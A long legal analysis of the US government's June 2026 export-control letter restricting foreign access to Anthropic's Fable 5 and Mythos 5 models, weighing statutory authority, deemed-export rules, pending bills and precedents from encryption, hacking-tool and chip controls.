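In June 2026 the US government cut foreign organizations off from Anthropic's newest models with a letter, and it may not have had the legal power to do so.

A company needs no special power to keep a list, because American businesses can generally choose their customers as long as they don't turn people away for a reason the law forbids, such as race. Rival developers would have to be more careful about agreeing on whom to exclude, because antitrust law restricts joint boycotts.

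Officials can also help choose partners if the developer agrees. Trump's June executive order, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary process for this and created no mandatory license. An executive order couldn't have created one on its own, because it can only direct agencies to use powers that Congress or the Constitution has already provided.

The legal problem arises when a developer refuses to take part. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether the government could make the next developer come forward. BIS runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Kessler replied that it had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that stayed away, and that the industry now knew this (S&P Global, 2026). How voluntary the process is therefore depends partly on whether those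 tools are lawful. The only one the government is known to have used against an AI model is the June 12 letter to Anthropic.

### The two grounds for the June 12 letter

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a single company to get a license for a given export by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The company gets no chance to comment first, and BIS doesn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers who might be involved in weapons programs.

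Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote Anthropic a much broader letter. It required a license before the company exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

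One possible legal basis is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A frontier model is a clear example of an emerging technology. The weak point is the procedure. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed an interagency and public-notice process. They read the statute as requiring that process before officials can control a new technology.

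Kessler answered part of this in July, saying that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. That may well be BIS's normal practice when it worries about a particular buyer of a familiar product. But the members of Congress were asking how a new kind of product comes under control, which Kessler's answer doesn't address.

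Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation aimed at foreign military intelligence services. BIS can use it to require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item doesn't have to be on a control list, which helped Lutnick because BIS was not enforcing any list entry for AI models. Mayer Brown thinks the risk has a factual basis, given the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models.

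But the order covered every foreign person. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, that means everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents, plus any organization not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer in Boston could use Fable 5 with a green card but not on a work visa. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and very few of them work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

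The best defense of this breadth is that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to dodge, since a Russian officer can open an account from Germany under a German name. But smugglers also route chips through third countries, and BIS has dealt with that problem more narrowly. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that took effect in November, responded to the danger of diversion by adding license requirements for five countries. Lutnick didn't explain why Anthropic's models needed a worldwide rule, or which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

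Neither the emerging-technology provision nor the military-intelligence regulation clearly supports Lutnick's order, which was both worldwide and immediate. The provision might support a worldwide rule if the department followed the right procedure, and the regulation might support an immediate order about users connected with the named countries.

### Three people and one model

Both provisions also require an export. If nothing leaves the country, the government has to show a "deemed export", which is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The rules treat that release as an export to the person's home country. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching these rules to cover the "mere usage" of a model. Whether the rules cover a particular use depends on who is using the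 model and what that person receives.

The government's case is strongest when, for example, an Indian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opens the model's weight files. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, since whoever has them has the technology itself. Giving them to the engineer is probably a release, which would make it a deemed export to India.

A defense lawyer could still argue that model weights are object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A file of billions of numbers looks more like object code. The government would reply that weights are technology, not software, which is how the Biden administration classified them in a rule that BIS never enforced. BIS deleted that classification in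 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so no entry on the control list now names model weights. BIS could still send a company an is-informed letter about them.

Winning this argument could hurt the government. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried officials. Lutnick seems to have recognized this, because his June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5.

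If a Brazilian student in California sends a prompt to Fable 5 on a server in the United States, nothing leaves the country, so the government has to show a deemed export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. The student gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal something about the underlying technology. Briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the chatbot. If a reply isn't a release, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

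**An architect in Germany sends the same prompt.** The deemed-export rule doesn't apply because the architect is abroad. The question is whether Anthropic has sent an item out of the country, and BIS has told companies for years that this sort of service doesn't count as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion that renting out computing power falls outside the export rules, as long as the provider doesn't export controlled software or technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explains that this is because the provider isn't shipping or transmitting anything controlled to the user. The bureau issued a second opinion, on cloud computing and deemed exports, in January 2011. In a third, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) reached the same conclusion about online stores whose customers use every feature of a program without downloading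 it.

The architect is in much the same position as a customer of one of those stores. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes BIS's position that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server without receiving code, a license key or controlled technology. Advisory opinions aren't statutes, and BIS can change its position, but Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these three and that the opinions were still on the BIS website after the June 12 letter went out.

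The answer could be different if a cloud company hosted a copy of the model in Frankfurt. Sending the weights there would be an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS could probably require a license for it. The government could then limit where developers host a powerful model, but this wouldn't make each question from a German customer an export.

Anthropic had another possible defense in § 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay considers it plausible because Fable 5 was on sale to the public. The exemption is an awkward fit, since Anthropic has never published the weights. But if letting people use a model counts as releasing it, as the government maintains, then letting everyone use it looks a lot like publishing it. This argument doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which was only ever available to those on a list.

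### The government's best replies

Government lawyers could argue that distillation lets a customer copy much of a model's skill by using it, without seeing the weights. The argument has become stronger since June because US agencies have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

But the regulations already deal with a similar problem. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it might justify requiring a license for customers who send millions of them. It doesn't justify requiring one for the student in California who asks for help with a statistics assignment, because that student hasn't copied anything.

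The government has a better argument that the model's answers can themselves be exports of controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 writes a working exploit for somebody in Germany, information has plainly left the country. The cloud opinions don't protect Anthropic against this argument. After the 2014 opinion, the National Law Review warned companies that a hosted service can export technology in the form of instructions, plans or technical assistance even if it sends its users no software.

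But very few of a model's answers are like that. A recipe or a cover letter isn't controlled technology. Lutnick also required a license for the models themselves, without basing his order on particular answers or naming a controlled item that they would help anybody build or use. An answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and BIS's own position is that potential access is not a release.

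To ban every foreign user on this theory, the government would have to claim that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous answers. That claim is more plausible for Mythos 5, where Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity filters on purpose, than for Fable 5. So the theory best supports something close to the arrangement Anthropic already had, with the filtered model sold worldwide, plus a government license for foreigners who want the unfiltered one.

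BIS could write such a rule openly. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the regulations, so that all developers would know which technical features worry the government. A published control would be a sounder basis for vetting foreign recipients than private letters, though BIS would still have to explain how using a hosted model amounts to an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

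The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill now in Congress, would supply much of the missing authority. It would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, if the secretary first determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

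Supporters mostly talk about Chinese companies renting advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy, but the wording could also cover a model on a server. It would apply to the student in California as well as the architect in Germany, because it depends on whether the user is away from the item, regardless of which country they are in.

Critics of the June 12 letter cite the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department can't already control remote access, since the House would otherwise have had no need to vote for that power. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) gives them some support, stating that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". But Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and a bill that has passed only one chamber isn't law. BIS's own opinions are better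 evidence of what the existing rules mean.

BIS's November rule addresses remote access through chip exports, without declaring that logging in to a computer is an export. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The chips physically cross a border, and BIS already regulates exports of that kind. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made some "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so the agency may be preparing to claim more authority.

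Even if the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, it would cover an AI model only if the model counted as an item under export law. The secretary would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but wouldn't need their approval. An is-informed letter isn't a regulation, so a secretary might be able to send another one without telling the committees.

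The bill has been in the Senate Banking Committee since the House passed it, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there has been no sign of a Senate vote since. On June 26 two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

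### Keeping a model from Americans

None of this would let the government keep a model from Americans. Export law concerns foreign countries and foreign persons, so an American company doesn't need an export license to serve an American customer at home.

The June 12 letter therefore never barred US citizens from using Mythos 5. Lutnick's list of June 26 approved more than a hundred American organizations, but none of them needed a license for its American staff. The list's main legal effect was to let these organizations give their foreign employees access to the model. An American hospital that was not on the list could have used Mythos 5 without a license if all its users were citizens or green-card holders and Anthropic was able and willing to verify this.

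Anthropic waited for the government's approval anyway. It may have found the checking impractical, or may not have wanted to test the point in the middle of a negotiation. OpenAI agreed to the government's request over its preview of GPT-5.6 without any export order. So far, officials have been able to decide which Americans get a model only because developers have cooperated. They would need a different law to bind a developer that refused.

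One possible authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the act to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It fits hosted models better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

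The Berman Amendment bars a president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Whether an AI model or its answers qualify is an open question, but in 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Act also applies only where a foreign interest is involved, so it's a poor tool for stopping a company in San Francisco from serving a bank in Ohio.

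The Defense Production Act of 1950 covers business between Americans. It lets a president make companies fill defense orders before others and allocate materials and services needed for national defense. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on large training runs. A future president might order a developer to serve the military and the power companies first.

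But the act is mainly about shortages. It allows a president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defense, and if defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A hosted model isn't scarce the way steel was in 1950, because the developer can serve another customer whenever it has the computing power. If computing power ran short, the act might justify serving defenders first. It would be much harder to use the act to deny the public a model that the developer had plenty of capacity to run, because the reason would be possible misuse rather than a shortage.

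| Legal power | Foreign employee with the weights, in the US | Foreign user in California | User in Germany | American user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export law today | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful, except for controlled information in the answers | Not covered |
| Export law with the Remote Access Security Act | Probably covered | Covered, if the model is a controlled item | Covered, if the model is a controlled item | Not covered |
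| Emergency economic powers | Possibly covered | Possibly covered, unless the model is informational material | Possibly covered, unless the model is informational material | Not covered without a foreign interest |
| Defense Production Act | A poor fit | Could be put behind defense users | Could be put behind defense users | Could be put behind defense users |

The FRONTIER Act would fill the gap in the last column by letting the secretary direct emergency orders at any category of user, but it hasn't passed either.

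The First Amendment would limit the government whichever law it used. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether it protects an AI model's answers, or whose speech they would be. Americans also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) when it struck down a restriction on mail from communist countries. An American denied access to a model could therefore bring a claim that the architect in Germany probably couldn't.

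The government would reply that it is restricting what a tool does, not what anybody says, because a working exploit breaks into a computer regardless of the ideas it expresses. That is a good argument for an order limited to exploits, but a bad one for a distribution list covering a general-purpose model, because the list also stops a novelist from asking the same model to edit a chapter. Courts are also suspicious when officials can grant or refuse permission to speak without published standards, and the government has published none for choosing trusted partners.

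Challengers still find national security cases hard to win. In 2013 the State Department warned Defense Distributed that it might have broken export rules by posting files for 3-D printed guns. The company took the files down and later sued. It failed to get a preliminary injunction, lost on appeal, and got permission to publish only through a settlement in 2018.

### Why no court has ruled

The June 12 letter led to one known lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes litigation technology, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was a good plaintiff because it is an American company with employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5.

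According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to throw out the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

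A week later the government lifted the order. Lutnick wrote on June 30 that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped the suit, so the judge never ruled on the question it raised. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports.

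If Legion had kept going, the government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. American courts decide only live disputes, so a challenge to an order usually ends when the order does. The D.C. Circuit, which would have heard any appeal in Legion's case, dismissed an export case for this reason in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). An arms exporter was challenging the State Department's policy of denying its license applications, and the department dropped the policy during the appeal. The judges also threw out the lower court's decision, so that ruling could no longer guide later cases.

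Defense Distributed's second lawsuit against the State Department ended similarly, after the government moved control of most gun files to the Commerce Department. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held that the company no longer had a dispute with the agency it had sued.

An exception applies when a defendant stops doing something just to escape a ruling and could easily start again. The exporter in the 2007 case couldn't use it, because the judges saw no reasonable expectation that the State Department would repeat its conduct. In the Texas case, the government had published its new rules months before the company sued, so the judge didn't see the change as a response to the litigation.

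Legion would have had a better argument than either of them. The government lifted its order seven days after the suit began, in a letter that it could reverse with another. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS still had its tools. But Anthropic had been negotiating with officials since mid-June, so the government could say that the talks, not the lawsuit, had ended the controls.

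A future plaintiff also couldn't rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law most people use to challenge federal agencies. It lets a judge overturn a decision that the agency hasn't properly explained, but Congress exempted decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act. The plaintiff would instead have to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted hastily.

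Anthropic was the obvious company to bring such a case, but it complied with the order and negotiated. A few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long fight over whether it could sell its best model would have looked bad to investors. Negotiating got its models back in 18 days. The next developer to receive such an order will probably make the same calculation, in which case the courts may not rule on that order either.

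## What export control shows about licensing by recipient

US officials were deciding which foreigners could have American technology long before they sent Anthropic the June 12 letter. A company applying for an ordinary export license names the product, the buyer and the intended use, and the government approves or refuses that sale. A distribution list that officials approve name by name works in much the same way, so earlier export controls give some idea of how it would fare.

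### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed the department's permission to sell it abroad. Only weak encryption was easy to export, which from 1992 mostly meant software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so breaking a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as much work as breaking a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message that the Netscape browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers.

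Netscape made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Americans had to go to some trouble to get the strong version, and many used the weak one.

Banks with foreign customers needed stronger encryption, so in 1997 officials approved an arrangement based on who the recipient was. The export browser contained the 128-bit code but used it only with websites that held a special certificate, which banks could get and most other sites couldn't. Because the code was already on people's computers, a free program called Fortify let them switch it on everywhere. In 1998 the government published broader categories of recipients. After a technical review of the product, a company could sell strong encryption to banks in 45 countries, and later to insurers, medical organizations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries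 of American firms, without a license for each customer.

Like those browsers, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one product with a capability switched off for most people. But Anthropic's filters run on a server, so customers can't patch them out the way Fortify's users patched their browsers.

Encryption spread despite the export controls mainly because people outside the United States already had the knowledge to build it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His company later printed PGP's source code in books, which it could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote their own software, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805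 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The distinction between books and software also led to lawsuits. Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success in court. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained his speech, because they gave officials too much discretion and did not require a judge to review refusals promptly. The government persuaded the court to withdraw that decision and rehear the case, then relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

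Officials went on controlling some code after the encryption suits, but the Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution allowed them to. The government changed its policy before it could lose, as it did in Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5. Hoefer (2026) nonetheless writes, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that after the encryption suits it was settled that governments can control code.

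Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to nongovernment customers in nearly every country after one technical review. They could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments.

A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, though it still recommended relaxing them. The controls also hurt defenders for longer than anyone intended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

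The case for restricting a hosted model that writes exploits is stronger than the case for restricting encryption. The model is more dangerous, since encryption mostly protects people, and it is easier to contain for a while.

### Hacking tools

The export controls that most closely match a model like Mythos are those on hacking tools. They come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and apply them under their own laws. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

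The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes the device run somebody else's instructions. They controlled the products that generate, deliver or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the malware itself, because then someone who carried an infected laptop across a border would break the law.

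This last category caused most of the problems. In May 2015, BIS proposed requiring a license to send these items to any country except Canada. It planned to look favorably on applications for some recipients, such as the foreign offices of American companies, but would normally refuse licenses for products that could exploit previously unknown flaws.

Security researchers pointed out that their own work would need licenses. BIS said researchers could still report a flaw freely, but an explanation of how to build an exploit for it could count as controlled technology. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might therefore have needed a license to demonstrate it to the people who had to fix it. Google said it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses.

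BIS dropped the proposal within months, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. BIS didn't bring its own version into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It includes a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which works roughly like this:

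| Recipient | Does the exporter need a license? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country such as Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| A government body in China, Russia or many other countries of concern | Usually, with some exceptions for investigating and responding to attacks |
| A private organization in China or Russia | Yes, unless it is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or an American company's subsidiary, or the exporter is helping to fix a flaw or respond to an attack |
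| Most others | No |

An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission. That is close to the line Anthropic draws between a penetration tester and a criminal. BIS publishes the categories and leaves the exporter to work out which one its customer belongs to, rather than approving customers by name in advance.

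Under this exception, an American company can generally send a hacking tool to a private bank in Shanghai if it has no reason to expect misuse. By contrast, the June 12 letter didn't allow Anthropic to let a bank in Munich use even the filtered version of its model.

A hacking tool has a limited set of functions, whereas a model can write a new exploit on request. That difference is a good reason to make the published categories stricter for a model, but not to do without them.

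Carefully selected recipients can still misuse what they are licensed to receive. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, and its defense ministry had to approve exports of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO sold Pegasus only to governments, but some of them used it against journalists and political opponents. In November 2021 the United States blacklisted NSO, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for such tools from 102 to 37.

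Officials had approved NSO's customers, so they didn't need to steal the tool or sneak onto the list. This gives Anthropic some reason to be more cautious about organizations that serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also limits what its partners may do, and most of them want to protect their own systems, whereas Pegasus's only purpose was to get into other people's phones.

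### Lists that permit and lists that forbid

BIS also keeps lists of named organizations. It created the Validated End-User program in 2007 so that trusted companies in China, and soon afterward in India, could receive certain goods at certain sites without a new license for each sale. Applicants must show a record of civilian work and accept visits from American officials.

The Entity List, which dates from 1997, works the opposite way. A foreign company can buy most ordinary goods until officials list it, after which its suppliers need licenses that BIS often refuses. BIS can add many names at once, as it did with 140 in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

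The same interagency committee decides on both lists, and its voting rules make it easier to restrict a company's access than to expand it. The committee needs a unanimous vote to make a company a validated end user but only a majority to remove it. For the Entity List, it needs a majority to add a company and a unanimous vote to take it off.

Project Glasswing resembles the Validated End-User program, while a public API whose developer bans abusive accounts resembles the Entity List. A ban's weakness is that the target can return under another name. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but took two more years to list several of its subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended that rule until November 9, 2026 (BIS, 2025). Anthropic described a similar problem when it accused Chinese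 developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

A list of approved recipients automatically excludes new shell companies, but it also excludes honest companies that nobody has vetted. Officials can also misjudge the companies they do vet. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was among the first validated end users in 2007, but BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2020.

In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China but gave the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix a waiver for their factories there. A year later, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting the supply of chips, it made the arrangement more durable by expanding the companies' validated end-user (VEU) status. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025) reports that after the change of administration, BIS decided the program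 was a loophole.

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations from the list, including a Dalian factory that SK hynix had bought from Intel, effective at the end of 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, the change left Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants needing licenses for equipment from their suppliers and even their own parent companies. BIS removed the Korean companies' plants because it had changed its mind about the policy, without accusing the companies of diverting anything.

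The companies now get annual licenses with quantity limits, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). They can bring in some equipment, but not to upgrade their technology or expand capacity. In November 2026, SK hynix wanted to install machines in an empty clean room in Dalian. The company regarded this as using space it already had, but US officials saw a possible expansion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that the officials were holding up approval, even though SK hynix argued that the extra production would help pay for new plants in New York.

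An AI company's trusted partner may likewise meet every condition and still lose access because an official, or the developer, decides that the list was a mistake. SK hynix at least keeps the machines already in its factories, whereas a partner that uses a hosted model loses the model when the developer cuts off access. The partner therefore has even more reason to want a fixed term and advance notice.

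Lists of permitted recipients are also slow to set up. Since early 2025, BIS has been vetting chip designers and packaging companies so that chip factories can tell whose orders are safe to fill. Four days before the scheme's deadline of April 13, 2026, BIS published a notice postponing it (BIS 2026). In November, the agency narrowed the options for unvetted designers, depending on where they or their parent companies were based (Morrison Foerster).

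### From chip letters to public rules

BIS has used is-informed letters for AI chips as well as AI models. In late August 2022 it sent them to Nvidia and AMD, limiting exports of their most powerful chips. On October 7 it published a rule for the whole industry (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). The letters stopped sales to a few countries for about six weeks while officials finished the rule. The letter to Anthropic stopped sales everywhere for 18 days, and no rule followed, so other developers still don't know what would lead BIS to send them one.

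Hoefer describes two ways the government could decide when to restrict a model. It could restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. The first approach leads to fewer controls, but officials have to know what every rival model can do. The second is much easier to administer, so Hoefer expects agencies to lean toward it.

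Officials can set more exact conditions for chips because chips can be counted. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a January 2026 rule, allows case-by-case review of some chip sales to China that were previously blocked. The seller has to arrange independent testing in the United States, and the buyer has to screen its own customers. For any given chip model, sales to China can also provide no more than half as much total computing power as sales to American customers. A regulator could set similar limits for a hosted model, such as a cap on the number of tokens a foreign customer may use, but a cap does little if a customer needs only one good exploit to cause harm.

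### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has written one general rule on exporting AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold.

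The rule had exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close partners**, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could get chips fairly freely, but for certain transactions they had to promise not to pass them on outside the group. According to JD Supra, that included renting them out over a network.
- **Most other countries**, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Each had a national cap for 2025 to 2027, outside which there was room for small orders and for data center operators with validated status.
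- **China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo.** BIS would normally refuse a license.

The cap for the middle tier was 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so each country could have had roughly 50,000 of them.

BIS's controls on model weights exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was a version of Hoefer's first approach, and it meant that controls on a closed model would end once people could download a better one. The White House's reported exemption for open models in 2026 has no such effect on closed models.

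BIS also controlled model weights but not the use of hosted models, as Mayer Brown notes. Unless an exception applied, a developer would have needed a license to put a powerful model in a data center in Warsaw, but not to let people in Warsaw use one hosted in Virginia. The Diffusion Rule therefore governed who could hold a model, and it wouldn't have given officials the power they claimed over Anthropic's customers.

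In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS came closest to regulating a service when it warned cloud companies to be suspicious if they helped train a covered model for a company based outside the favored countries. The customer might transfer the weights to its home country, and the cloud company could then be partly responsible.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 says BIS rescinded the rule that month, but official documents show that this was premature. The Commerce Department "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF.

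In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department hadn't taken the steps needed to remove it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that it had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept a few provisions, including an exception for chip manufacturing.

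A rule that had never been enforced thus stayed on the books for 22 months, which left companies unsure whether an older control, on chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, still applied. BIS had to issue guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

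The Diffusion Rule shows how hard it is to keep allies' support after telling some of them they are in the second tier. Nobody tried the country tiers, so we don't know whether they would have kept AI capabilities contained.

### Remote use of chips

Meanwhile, Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in other countries' data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese firms this kind of remote access. An inspector at such a data center could confirm that every chip was there without learning who was using it.

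The November rule targets this gap. It requires a license for chips going to data centers that will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies from embargoed countries. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

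Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, which it considers less dangerous.

This is the export rule most like a distribution list for a hosted model, since it makes the provider of a remote service responsible for knowing its customers. It is also far better designed than the June 12 letter. The data center must find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, which is difficult but easier than checking the nationality of every person who logs in. The rule disregards small customers, and BIS is taking public comments on it until January. A rule for models could include all of these features, if Congress gave BIS the power to write one.

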